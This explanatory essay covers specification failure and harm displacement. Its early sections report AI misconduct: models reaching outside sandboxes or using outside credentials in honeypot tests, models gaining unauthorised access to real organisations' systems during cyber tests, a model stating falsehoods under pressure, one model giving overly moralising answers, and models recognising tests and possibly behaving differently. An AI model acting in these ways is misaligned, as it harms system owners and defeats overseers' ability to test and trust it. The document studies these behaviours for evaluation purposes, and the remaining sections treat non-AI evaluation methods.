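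A Chinese-language report by 杨 (2026), *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, adds that Siren has 26 flawed sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios. The prompt may stress urgency or ask the model to search for something, but it never tells the model to leave the sandbox or permits it to use anything outside. A second, secure sandbox surrounds the flawed one, so no real system is at risk.

The newest models do far better than those of a few months ago. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, used files or credentials from outside a weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. The result also matters to people outside the limited group of organisations with access to Mythos, because Fable, the version open to everyone,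 is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

How often the new models misbehave depends on what one counts:

| What the model did | Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reached outside the sandbox, or tried to | 21% to 32% | Not given |
| Used files or credentials from outside | 3.1% (Mythos 5.2), 3.3% (Opus 5.5) | 39% |
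| Used outside resources without reasonable authorisation | 0.6% to 1.6% | 25.8% |

The figures in the middle row come from Anthropic's release two weeks earlier, so the scenarios behind them may differ slightly. Together the rows suggest that the new models still connect through the gap quite often but seldom take anything. That is a real improvement in conduct, but it is less comforting to someone whose system an agent could damage just by connecting to it.

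Anthropic has not fully established why the new models improved, but it thinks training them to respect boundaries may have helped. If that training closely resembled Siren, the models may have improved more in Siren than elsewhere, as happened with the chat tests in the reward-hacking study. Testing the models in different sandboxes, written by people who had not seen Siren or the training tasks, would help to show whether this happened.

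Attempts to reach outside the sandbox also fell by 68% to 96% when the prompt described the sandbox and its limits and told the model to stop and report if it lacked permission. When Anthropic combined these instructions with a tool for reporting flaws and with "auto mode", which checks an agent's actions before they run, unauthorised use fell to zero in five of the models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5. But O’Rahilly and Kaviani had also used Siren to tune auto mode, so the test favours auto mode. Anthropic says that none of these measures replaces fixing the sandbox. A properly secured sandbox protects the systems outside it from any agent that can't find a way out, however the agent was trained.

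Progress on one behaviour doesn't guarantee progress on others. In Siren, Mythos 5.1 used outside resources without authorisation in 12.7% of scenarios, half as often as Mythos 5. Yet Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often followed instructions to state things it knew to be false. Anthropic also found that Sonnet 5 flattered users less than its predecessor but gave slightly more answers that were too discouraging or moralising. A single failure rate is therefore a poor summary of a model's conduct, though neither result shows that fixing one fault caused the other.

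### When a model recognises a test

Mythos 5.2 also stated more often than other recent Claude models that it might be in a test. Pogorelec reported that, according to Anthropic, this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would have an excellent record in Siren.

Developers call this recognition evaluation awareness. A model may express it in words, or it may show up only in the model's internal activity, which researchers can partly read. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examined Anthropic's figures from a different set of tests, its automated audits of behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness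 of being tested was connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, against 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

If Mythos 5.2 recognised the test in 43% of sandbox scenarios, that awareness would explain only part of the fall in misuse from Mythos 5's 39% to 3.1%. Even if the model never misused anything in those scenarios, its misuse rate in the other 57% would be about 5.4%, still far below 39%. On the same assumption, it would have had to recognise about 92% of the scenarios to match Mythos 5's rate in the rest.

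This makes it likely that much of the improvement is real, though the calculation uses the 43% figure from the audits. A sandbox with a convenient way out and a useful file just outside may look much more like a test than an ordinary audit conversation does, so the share could be much higher there.

Awareness might also have the opposite effect. A model that identifies a situation as a simulation may do things it would avoid in a situation it identified as affecting real people. Its test results would then look worse than its behaviour in real use. cheema mainly complains that Anthropic reports how often awareness occurs but gives little or no estimate of its effect in either direction. The complaint seems fair, because a reader can't judge from the frequency alone whether to trust the 3.1% more or less.

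Researchers could start by comparing the scenarios in which the model mentioned a test with those in which it didn't, but this would not be enough because the most artificial scenarios may also be the most tempting. They could get a better estimate by dampening the internal activity associated with recognising a test and rerunning the same scenarios. If misuse stayed near 3%, the suspicion would matter much less. In its written principles, Anthropic already asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested.

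### When the simulation was real

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were switched off. In nine of 43 runs, it took actions that went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

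In four other incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left it connected. A model that believed the evaluators had no reason to think anyone could be hurt, though the effect on the systems' owners was the same either way.

The number of known incidents depended on where Anthropic looked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first found three in about 141,000 transcripts. The company had overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and found a fourth incident there in August. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million in which an initial scan found signs of internet access. The wider search found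 the same four incidents and no others as serious.

This is much stronger evidence than the first search, and the company deserves credit for publishing its omission. But the reviewer was a Claude model looking for misconduct by Claude models, and it might overlook the same things they do. People could check a random sample of the unflagged transcripts, as a bank could with its unflagged customers.

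Records of ordinary use can reveal problems that tests miss. In its monitoring of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it checked, and judged that the model had taken them to finish the user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own. At that rate, 100 million responses could include almost 10,000 such actions, and the monitoring counts only those it detects. When an agent breaks into a system, the system's owner may notice even if the developer's monitoring misses it, so reports from outsiders would help check the developer's count.

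## Did the deployer specify the wrong goal?

In each of the six cases somebody chose a figure to watch, and the figure left something out. The cases differ in who chose it and in how much the deployer knew about what was missing:

| Case | Who chose the measure | What it left out | Did the deployer know? | Who bore the remaining harm | Evidence of displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition in supermarkets | The retailers | Theft and violence at other shops | Unclear; they published no check | Other shops' staff, if offenders moved | None either way |
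| Scam adverts | Regulators and Meta | Victims in other countries; adverts that regulators' searches missed | Yes, from its own tests | Users in countries without verification | Strong that it happened; amount unknown |
| Harmful posts | The platforms | Private messages; distressing posts that break no rule; other apps | Largely, from Instagram's own survey | Teenagers; people targeted on fringe sites | Mixed: weak within Reddit, strong for Parler |
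| Bank alerts | Banks, and the regulator for refunds | Crime the model missed; payments outside the refund rule | Partly; banks hear of fraud but seldom of laundering | Customers without a right to a refund | Suggestive |
| Police patrols and cameras | Police forces and researchers | In Croydon, crime in nearby streets | Researchers usually checked; the Met published no check | Residents nearby, if crime moved | The best studied; usually partial, and likelier for theft |
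| Language models | The developers | What users do next; agentic tasks | Partly; developers published some of the gaps | Users, and owners of systems that agents enter | None on users changing chatbots; one experiment found misconduct outside chat |

A deployer may have chosen the wrong metric by mistake, unless it knew what the metric left out, in which case the choice was deliberate. Only Meta is known to have measured harm moving elsewhere and then decided against the remedy its staff had identified.

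### The argument that the specification was at fault

AI researchers would probably look first for a specification failure. The argument that these cases are examples of one goes:

1. The deployer wanted less harm.
2. It set the system a proxy, something measurable that stood in for the harm.
3. The system improved the proxy.
4. The harm did not fall to match.
5. So the specification was at fault.

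Most of the deployers wanted less harm, at least on their own premises. Meta did too, but it was willing to give up only a limited amount of money to reduce it. According to the Reuters articles in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, executives gave Mark Zuckerberg a plan in October 2024 to concentrate on countries where they feared regulators would act soon. The limit on the team that vetted advertisers, 0.15% of revenue, came to about $135 million in a half-year when Meta took in $90 billion. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, denied that the company acts against scams only when forced, and its targets require the share of revenue from scams and other banned adverts to fall every year to 2027.

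It is less often true that anyone gave the system a proxy as its goal. The supermarkets' software matches faces. Nobody trained it to reduce logged thefts, though managers judge the whole scheme by the log. Meta's ad auction exists mainly to sell advertising space, although the company also uses it to charge suspected scammers more. The auction was working as designed when it moved a blocked advert from Taiwan to another country. The idea that someone specified the wrong goal fits better where developers reward a model for code that passes automatic checks, or train a chatbot on the guides they later use to grade it.

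This explanation also fits Meta's written rules on scams. Police in Singapore gave the company 146 examples of scams aimed at people there, and Meta's staff found that only 23% broke the rules. The others, which included fake concert tickets and job adverts from people posing as big technology companies, broke "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". Software that enforced the rules perfectly would have left about 112 of the 146 scams up.

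The proxy did not always improve, either. In Philadelphia, property crime fell in the areas that marked police cars patrolled, but the drop could have been due to chance.

The claim that harm did not fall as much as the measured symptom has the least support. It holds for Taiwan, where Meta's staff tracked the adverts to other countries, and for the Anthropic experiment in which safety training fixed a model's behaviour only in chats. The evidence from Germany is against it, since attacks on refugees fell along with hateful posts. Nobody knows what happened to theft in the shops around Foodstuffs' and Sainsbury's stores, so this premise of the argument is unsupported in those two cases.

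Even where all four premises hold, the conclusion also requires that a better specification would have done more good. A police force could count every crime in the city and still have nothing better to send than a patrol car that thieves can avoid. Testing this requires changing the target and seeing what happens, which researchers did in one case outside the six.

### A health programme that predicted cost

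American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are scarce, so hospitals use software to find the patients who need them most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), examined one of the most widely used products at a large teaching hospital. It worked like this:

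1. The software took a patient's insurance claims for the past year, including diagnoses, medicines and costs. It did not use race.
2. It predicted how much the patient's care would cost in the following year.
3. The hospital automatically put forward patients whose scores were in the top 3%. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who decided whether to enrol them.

The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients with what happened to them the next year. The software treated both groups about equally in forecasting cost. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, the average cost that year was $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

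The algorithm was a much worse guide to illness than to cost. At the score that triggered automatic referral, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. This was because hospitals and insurers spent about $1,800 a year less on a Black patient than on a White patient with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in doctors, and doctors' own prejudices. With that gap in spending, even a perfect forecast of cost would have ranked a Black patient below an equally sick White patient.

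The researchers then trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only what each had to predict. They looked at the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest:

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs from its top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
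| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. That group accounted for more of the total illness but included fewer of the most expensive patients, which matters if the programme is meant to save money.

The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and got the same result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

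The researchers also ran a simulation in which they swapped healthier White patients for sicker Black ones until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off for automatic referral. This raised the Black share of patients referred automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. None of the retrained models came close to a share that high.

Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the most predicted illness within each band of scores. A deployer who relies on human review to make up for a poor target should probably expect a similarly small correction.

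This is a much clearer specification failure than any of the six cases, because the same software with a different target chose noticeably different people. The study shows who would have been offered help under each target, but not whether anyone's health would have improved. Predicting cost was also a reasonable choice for part of the programme's purpose, since the programme was partly meant to cut costs, as the researchers acknowledge. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) adds that cost was less a naive choice than a natural result of the data hospitals keep, much of which they collect to bill insurers.

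### When the deployer got what it wanted

An economist might say that Meta specified its goal correctly, because the company got what it wanted and the harm fell on other people. Economists call harm to people who had no part in a decision a negative externality, and the usual remedy is to make whoever causes it bear the cost.

Carrier Management (2025) describes documents that support this reading. One analysis predicted that if a single country forced advertisers to verify themselves, they would "shift their harm to other countries", so the company could identify the problem without a better measure. It also knew how to check identities, because it had required documents and a confirmed US address from American political advertisers since 2018. A firm that verifies advertisers for Google quoted at least $20 per advertiser, which one document described as too expensive. Stone said the firm's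 process was too slow, regardless of price. Managers also worried about losing sales of paid verification badges, which cost businesses up to $349.99 a month.

Another analysis estimated that Meta could lose as much as $9.3 billion if Europe and Britain made it liable for its users' scam losses. That is close to the roughly $10 billion that universal verification might have cost in its first year, based on the documents' highest estimate of lost revenue. Under such a law, verification might pay for itself even if Meta's goals stayed the same.

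British banks provide some evidence that this works. Frontier Economics found that once receiving banks had to pay half of each refund, they looked harder for criminals' accounts, using software they could have bought earlier.

One way to tell an externality from an honest mistake is to look at what the organisation does when it learns of the harm. The manufacturer of the health software checked the finding on its own data and began working on a new target with its critics, who were unpaid. Meta found the problem itself, planned to announce universal verification, and then cancelled the plan. It promised much wider checks in March 2026, after Reuters published the documents.

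The diagnosis fits supermarkets less well. If a banned man steals from the chemist instead, the chemist suffers a loss that the supermarket's cameras helped cause, but the supermarket earns nothing from the theft. Meta was paid each time it showed a rerouted advert, and its own system chose who saw it. Meta is therefore much more responsible for displaced harm than a shop is, even if both displaced the same amount.

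### Rewarding what can be measured

Perhaps the people who run a system want to reduce harm, but their employer rewards them for something else. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) provides the standard economic model of this problem. Its opening example is a proposal to pay teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, but opponents expect them to drop whatever the test leaves out, such as curiosity and clear writing.

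In a simple version of the model, a worker divides her time between two tasks, and her employer can measure only one. Her pay is β + αx, where β is a fixed wage, x is her measured result and α is the bonus per unit. An hour of either task tires her equally, and she will happily work eight hours without a bonus.

If α is zero, she has no reason to prefer either task, so she splits her time as the employer asks. If α is even slightly above zero, she spends all her time on the measured task, because only that task earns her extra money. Suppose the value of her work is the hours on one task multiplied by the hours on the other. With a fixed wage, she spends four hours on each, and the value is 16. With a bonus, she might work ten hours, but all on the measured task, so the value is zero.

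A fixed wage can therefore work better than a bonus even when the measure is accurate and the worker responds to it eagerly. Holmstrom and Milgrom show more generally that the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the bonus should be for any other task that competes with it for attention. This changes if the tasks help each other. For example, if working through alerts makes a fraud investigator better at spotting missed frauds, a bonus for alerts is safe.

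Another remedy in the model, besides flat pay, is to divide the work. One employee does the easily measured work and gets a strong incentive, and another does the rest for a fixed wage. A platform could reward one team for reducing user reports and pay a separate team a salary to look for scams that nobody reports.

None of the six cases shows how staff bonuses depended on the measure, so applying the model to employees remains a guess. The model explains more if the company is the worker and the regulator is the employer. Japanese officials could see only what their searches returned, not how many scam adverts were running, and Meta put its effort into the searches. Sandeep Abraham, a former Meta fraud investigator, called the practice "regulatory theater". He left the company in 2023, before the Japanese clean-up, so his comment is expert opinion rather than a first-hand account.

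But Meta differs from the employee in the model because it loses money by blocking advertisers. The employee doesn't mind which task she does, so removing the bonus is enough to bring her back to the neglected one. If the Japanese ministry had just stopped searching the library, Meta would have had even less reason to look for scams. A regulator needs either a measure much closer to the harm, such as victims' total losses, or a rule that makes the company pay for those losses.

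### When a prediction does not say what would help

A deployer could choose a perfect target, pay for all the harm, reward its staff sensibly, and still buy the wrong kind of tool. Most of these systems estimate who or what is risky, and Liu and colleagues point out that this is different from estimating what would reduce the risk.

They illustrate the difference with two decisions. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella only needs to know whether it will rain, because an umbrella works in the rain and doesn't affect the weather. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug needs to know how the patient would do with it and without it, and she can't learn that from a forecast of how ill the patient will become.

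Write Y(0) for the chance of a bad outcome without help and Y(1) for the chance with help. A risk model estimates Y(0), but the benefit of helping is Y(0) − Y(1). Suppose a job centre has 100 places on a training course and two groups of jobseekers:

| | Chance of long unemployment without the course | Chance with the course | Cases prevented by 100 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk group | 80% | 78% | 2 |
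| Lower-risk group | 40% | 20% | 20 |

An accurate risk model would give the places to the higher-risk group and waste most of them. Something similar happened in an American scheme that required unemployed people to use employment and training services if they seemed likely to claim benefits the longest. Liu and colleagues cite a 2003 study in which Black and others improved the predictions and found that the expected length of a claim was generally unrelated to how much the services helped.

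Organisations can still have good reasons to help the people at greatest risk. Many people think the worst off should come first even if they benefit less, and risk is much easier to estimate than benefit. Liu and colleagues accept both reasons but want organisations to state them openly, so that nobody mistakes a moral preference for a claim about efficiency.

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) criticises systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make a decision about that person, such as whether to jail a defendant before trial. If a student is likely to drop out because her family is moving to another city, tutoring won't keep her. Predictions also steer institutions towards responses that fit the prediction. A court that scores defendants on how likely they are to miss a hearing may detain the high scorers when it could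 have helped them get to court.

Wang and colleagues chose eight important systems, from credit scoring to child protection, and found at least partial evidence of seven recurring flaws in every one. For several systems, much of that evidence was circumstantial or came from similar products. In their 2023 draft, they called the whole category "presumptively illegitimate". In the abstract of the version published in 2024, they instead concluded that such systems "fail on their own terms". Even that seems too sweeping, since prediction has sometimes helped. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, cited by Liu and colleagues, data-assisted advising raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points. A dropout warning system in Wisconsin schools had little or no effect. The difference may be due to what the advisers did with the information.

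Few of the six cases fall strictly within Wang and colleagues' definition. They exclude software that sends police to places, because it makes no decision about individuals, and a face-recognition camera identifies someone whom staff have already listed. The distinction between prediction and help still applies to them:

- When a thief uses a stolen card, blocking the payment is close to the umbrella. If the bank is right about the payment, the block works.
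- When a customer believes in a fake investment, a block is more like the drug. Some customers will stop, and others will pay from another bank.
- In Philadelphia, officers in three groups of districts had the same kind of map, but property crime seemed to fall only where police sent marked cars. The forecast of where crime would happen did not tell them that.

Estimating the benefit of each intervention would not by itself detect displacement. Liu and colleagues note that the usual methods assume that what an organisation does to one person does not affect anyone else's outcome. A supermarket could correctly find that banning a man prevents ten thefts in its own shop without learning that he then commits ten next door.

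### The case for treating symptoms

A deployer accused of treating symptoms can often reply that it had no way to treat the cause. The cause may be unknown. For example, Anthropic has not fully established why its newer models take less from outside a sandbox, let alone why models do it at all. The cause may also be slow to change, as drug dependence usually is, or outside the deployer's control. A bank can stop a payment, but it can't take down the advert that led to it.

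Reducing a symptom also has value in itself. New Zealand's Office of the Privacy Commissioner found that the Foodstuffs trial reduced harmful behaviour, especially serious violence. A cashier who is not punched has benefited, even if no one ever deals with the attacker's reasons. Wang and colleagues, who call decision software a "band-aid" on broken hiring systems, concede that removing it without changing the institution would not address the root cause either.

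The defence seems sound when the deployer's claim matches what it measured and the relief does not make other people worse off.

Foodstuffs North Island comes fairly close to meeting the first. In one announcement, it claimed a 16% reduction in serious harm in its trial stores and disclosed the 41% rise in recorded crime across the chain. The New Zealand minister who praised face recognition and the British regulator that praised its own refund rule both claimed more than the evidence supported. OpenAI can fairly claim that people in distress get better answers, but not yet that fewer of them come to harm.

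Showing that nobody else is worse off is much harder. The Foodstuffs trial scanned faces almost 226 million times, counting repeat visits, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that the woman wrongly told to leave a Rotorua supermarket took a discrimination claim to the Human Rights Review Tribunal. The trial could not show whether staff at other shops were also worse off. Meta's checks in Taiwan clearly fail this condition, because people in other countries saw more of the adverts blocked there. Blocking a stolen card mostly meets it, since few honest customers lose more than some time.

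The second condition is too strict for a family that fits a good lock. The lock may send the burglar next door, but the family has few other options and can't find out where the burglar went, and nobody thinks they should have left the door open. This defence is less convincing for a company with thousands of shops, and hardly convincing at all for one whose own software picks the next victim. A large deployer whose system makes some people worse off could still justify it by showing that total harm fell substantially and by helping those people.

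Reducing a symptom can also weaken the pressure to fix the underlying problem. Japan decided against compulsory verification after its officials' searches found no scams. Meta's clean-up had some value because it removed real scams, but it may have deprived Japanese users of a measure that would have protected them better. A deployer that defends its system as a stopgap should therefore be willing to name the lasting fix that is meant to replace it.

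### What each diagnosis asks of deployers, vendors and regulators

The diagnoses can overlap, and Meta's case fits at least two of them. They lead to different duties:

| Diagnosis | Deployer | Vendor | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target was wrong | Name the harm it wants to reduce, and change the target when the two diverge | Disclose exactly what the model predicts, and test other targets | Ask what the model predicts and whom it serves badly |
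| Others paid | Look for harm outside its own premises and accept a share of the cost | Warn customers when a product may push harm onto others | Make the deployer pay for harm it causes, wherever the victims are |
| People were rewarded for what could be measured | Weaken bonuses tied to the count, and give someone else the unmeasured work | Avoid contracts that pay for fewer alerts alone | Avoid judging companies by a figure they can tidy up |
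| Prediction was the wrong tool | Decide what will follow a prediction, and test whether it helps | Supply evidence of benefit as well as accuracy | Require that evidence before high-stakes use |

In the health case, each hospital saw only its own patients, but the vendor could check millions and correct the product for all its customers. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic build the systems they run, so they have a vendor's duties as well as a deployer's.

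Critics of a predictive system usually have to show that it does damage, often without access to the data. Wang and colleagues would instead treat the system as illegitimate until its developer has answered the objections they raise. They would ask for more when the decision is severe, when people can't go elsewhere, or when a government makes it. A defendant, for example, can't choose another court, while a supermarket's customers can usually shop somewhere else. It seems reasonable to put the burden of proof on the deployer in proportion to those stakes, since it holds the records and chose to use the system.

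Regulators can also specify the wrong goal, as Japan's searches and the gaps in Britain's refund rule suggest. Paz proposes that regulators simulate how companies will respond to a rule before adopting it. In Britain, a simulation might have shown that criminals would turn to international transfers. It would have helped less in Taiwan, because even if regulators had foreseen where the adverts would go, they had no duty to protect people in India or Brazil. Only Meta, or an agreement among several governments, could have protected users in all three countries.

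## How an impact evaluation can catch harm that has moved

A deployer can measure its system's effect in good faith, with a respectable method, and still count displaced harm as prevented harm. Suppose a supermarket chain puts face recognition in 50 shops and keeps 50 similar shops without it for comparison. Every shop starts with 100 thefts a month. Afterwards, the shops with face recognition have 84 a month each and the comparison shops have 116, because some thieves have moved from the first group to the second.

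The chain's analysts might use difference-in-differences, the method that researchers applied to Germany's law on hateful posts. They take the change in the shops with cameras and subtract the change in the comparison shops:

(84 − 100) − (116 − 100) = −16 − 16 = −32

The chain would report that cameras cut theft by 32 a month per shop, but the cameras prevented no thefts. Together, the 100 shops had 10,000 thefts a month before the cameras and still have 10,000. The calculation counts each displaced theft twice, once when it disappears from a shop with cameras and again when it turns up in a comparison shop. This happens because the analysts assume that, without cameras, theft would have risen everywhere as it did in the comparison shops.

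Difference-in-differences assumes no interference between units. Here that means the number of thefts in one shop must not depend on whether another shop has cameras, but it plainly does. Evaluators often pay more attention to the assumption of common trends, that theft would have changed at the same rate in both groups without the cameras. But the result would be just as wrong even if these shops had had identical trends for ten years. Choosing the shops by lottery wouldn't help either, since thieves can move between randomly chosen shops just as easily.

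The error is smaller when only some of the crime moves. In an example from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 48*, crime falls from 100 to 75 in the treated area, rises from 100 to 110 next door, and stays at 100 in a distant area. An evaluator who compares the treated area with the one next door reports a reduction of 35, when the true reduction is 15.

The same method can also understate a success when the benefits spread to the comparison shops. If thefts fall by d in each treated shop and rise by s in each comparison shop, difference-in-differences gives a reduction of d + s, while the true reduction for each pair of shops is d − s. If thefts fall in the comparison shops too, s is negative. With a fall of 16 in each treated shop and 10 in each comparison shop, the estimated reduction is 6 and the true one is 26. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 51* warns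 that an evaluator could wrongly dismiss a response for this reason.

### Listing where the harm could go

An evaluator has to decide where to look for displaced harm, preferably before the system starts. The British government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* recommends writing a theory of change, which explains how the system should produce its results, what that depends on, and what could go wrong. It also suggests a "pre-mortem", a meeting in which people assume the project has failed and propose reasons. A supermarket could ask its guards to imagine that logged thefts have halved while thefts in the town haven't changed, and guess where the thieves went.

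Their list might look like this, next to one for a platform that verifies advertisers in a single country:

| What could change | Supermarket with face recognition | Platform that verifies advertisers |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Shops within walking distance or on the same bus route | Other countries that the same advertisers had chosen |
| Method | Masks, or tricks at the self-checkout | Rented accounts, or direct messages instead of adverts |
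| Target | Delivery vans and stockrooms | Buyers of health products instead of investors |
| Group | Staff of small shops that can't afford guards | Users in countries where adverts cost less |

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Assessing Displacement* advises evaluators to include only the forms of displacement for which they can give a logical reason. After a project to gate the alleys behind houses, for example, burglars might start coming in through the front, break into businesses instead, or turn to robbery nearby.

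Since offenders tend to stay near places they know, the supermarket's list can be fairly short. The platform's list may have to be longer, because an advertising system can reach another continent just as easily.

Evaluators should also publish the list of places they will check for displaced harm before they see any results. If they check 20 places afterwards, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, they should expect one apparent case of displacement even if nothing has moved. Someone who would prefer to find no displacement can also choose the places selectively. The UK government's *Summary of Magenta Book Updates* (2026) includes an expectation that evaluators will preregister their work, or publish their plans in advance, where this is proportionate. Companies could preregister their own evaluations too.

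### Measuring three zones

The evaluator then needs two comparison areas, one nearby and one distant. Offenders should be able to reach the nearby area easily, so that displacement shows up there. The distant area should lie outside their usual territory, perhaps across a river or a motorway, so that it shows what would have happened anyway.

Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *The geographical movement of a crime*, describe a measure that they developed for this purpose, the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ). Let A be the number of crimes in the treated zone, B the number in the nearby zone and C the number in the distant comparison zone, with 0 for the period before and 1 for the period after:

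WDQ = (B1/C1 − B0/C0) / (A1/C1 − A0/C0)

Take these monthly thefts:

| Zone | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A: treated | 200 | 120 |
| B: nearby | 300 | 350 |
| C: distant comparison | 1,000 | 1,000 |

1. Relative to the distant zone, nearby thefts rise from 0.30 to 0.35, a change of +0.05.
2. Relative to the distant zone, thefts in the treated zone fall from 0.20 to 0.12, a change of −0.08.
3. Dividing +0.05 by −0.08 gives −0.625.

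The treated shops avoided 80 thefts a month, while thefts nearby rose by 50, or 62.5% of that number. Assuming the cameras caused the rise, they prevented a net 30 thefts a month.

A negative quotient means displacement, and a positive one means diffusion of benefits. A value between 0 and −1 means some of the avoided crime moved. Below −1, more crime appeared nearby than disappeared from the treated zone, which the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing considers unlikely in practice. Above 1, the nearby zone benefited more than the treated one.

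Dividing by C removes changes that affect the whole region. Suppose theft everywhere had also risen by 10%, so that it went from 200 to 132 in the treated zone, from 300 to 385 in the nearby zone and from 1,000 to 1,100 in the distant zone. The raw counts fall by 68 in the treated zone and rise by 85 nearby, as if the cameras had increased theft overall, but the quotient is still −0.625.

A companion formula gives the number of crimes prevented across both zones:

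Total net effect = (A0 × C1/C0 − A1) + (B0 × C1/C0 − B1)

In the original example this is 80 − 50 = 30. With the 10% rise it is 88 − 55 = 33.

The quotient is useful only if crime in the treated zone clearly fell. If thefts there had gone from 200 to 198 while nearby thefts went from 300 to 310, the WDQ would be −5. That would suggest severe displacement, although both changes could easily be due to chance.

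Bowers and Johnson applied the measure to schemes in a Home Office anti-burglary programme. Where burglary fell, they found that the benefits were more likely to spread to the surrounding area than the burglary was to move there.

A very large nearby zone can hide displaced crime, as one of the Bogotá researchers warned, and a very small one may miss most of it. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing suggests trying both a smaller and a larger zone. Evaluators could also measure the area around the distant zone, to see how such areas change when nobody nearby has installed anything.

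The nearby zone can be some distance away. In an example from Charlotte, North Carolina, a railway line made it easier for thieves to break into cars in the car parks along it. The Center advises watching another car park further along the line and choosing comparison car parks away from the railway. For an advertising platform, the nearby countries are those where the same advertisers were already trying to reach people, however far away those countries are.

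The method can also detect harm that moves to a different time. If police run cameras only at weekends, offenders may wait until Monday. In such a case, the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing treats Monday and Friday as the nearby zone and Tuesday to Thursday as the distant one.

### Varying the share of places treated

The three-zone method requires a good guess about where harm will go within the region. In *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, Crepon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) used a design that depends less on guessing. They studied a French programme that gave intensive job-search help to young graduates who had struggled to find stable work. If two graduates want the same job, helping one of them may only change who gets it.

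The researchers, whose steps appear in slides by Crepon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, proceeded like this:

1. They sorted 235 local areas into 47 groups of five similar areas.
2. Within each group, they randomly assigned the areas to different shares of eligible job seekers who would be offered help: 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%.
3. In each area, they held a lottery to decide which job seekers would get the offer.

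This design, often called randomised saturation, let the researchers compare people who were offered help both with neighbours who were not and with people in areas where nobody was.

According to a summary of the trial by the research centre J-PAL, people who were offered help were 2.5 percentage points more likely than their neighbours to have a long-term job after eight months. But those neighbours were 2.1 points less likely to have one than people in areas without the programme. The offer of help had therefore raised people's chances by only about 0.4 points, a difference small enough to be chance. If the trial had only used a lottery within each area, the 2.5 points would have looked like a success. After a year, even the 2.5-point advantage had disappeared.

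Displacement was worst where eligible job seekers competed for few jobs. In the most competitive areas, the neighbours were 7.7 percentage points less likely to have long-term work than people in areas without the programme.

The amount of displacement is uncertain, even though the trial included nearly 30,000 people. Taken literally, the estimates mean that in an area where half the job seekers were offered help, the average chance of having a job fell by 0.85 percentage points. It seems unlikely that coaching graduates destroyed jobs, so the displacement estimate of 2.1 points may be too high. An earlier, more favourable analysis in the slides looked at unemployed people after six months. It found a net gain of 1.9 points for those offered help, and displacement only among men.

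A supermarket chain could use the same design by randomly choosing what share of its shops in each town gets cameras. If thieves only move between the chain's own shops, the results would look like this:

| Share of shops with cameras | Thefts per shop with cameras | Thefts per shop without | Difference | Average for all the chain's shops in town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None installed | 100 | None | 100 |
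| 25% | 84 | 105 | 21 | 100 |
| 50% | 84 | 116 | 32 | 100 |
| 75% | 84 | 148 | 64 | 100 |

The averages show that the cameras prevented no thefts. If each camera shop had prevented 16 thefts without displacing any, the averages would have fallen to 96, 92 and 88. An analyst who compared shops only within each town would instead conclude that cameras work three times as well when the chain installs them widely.

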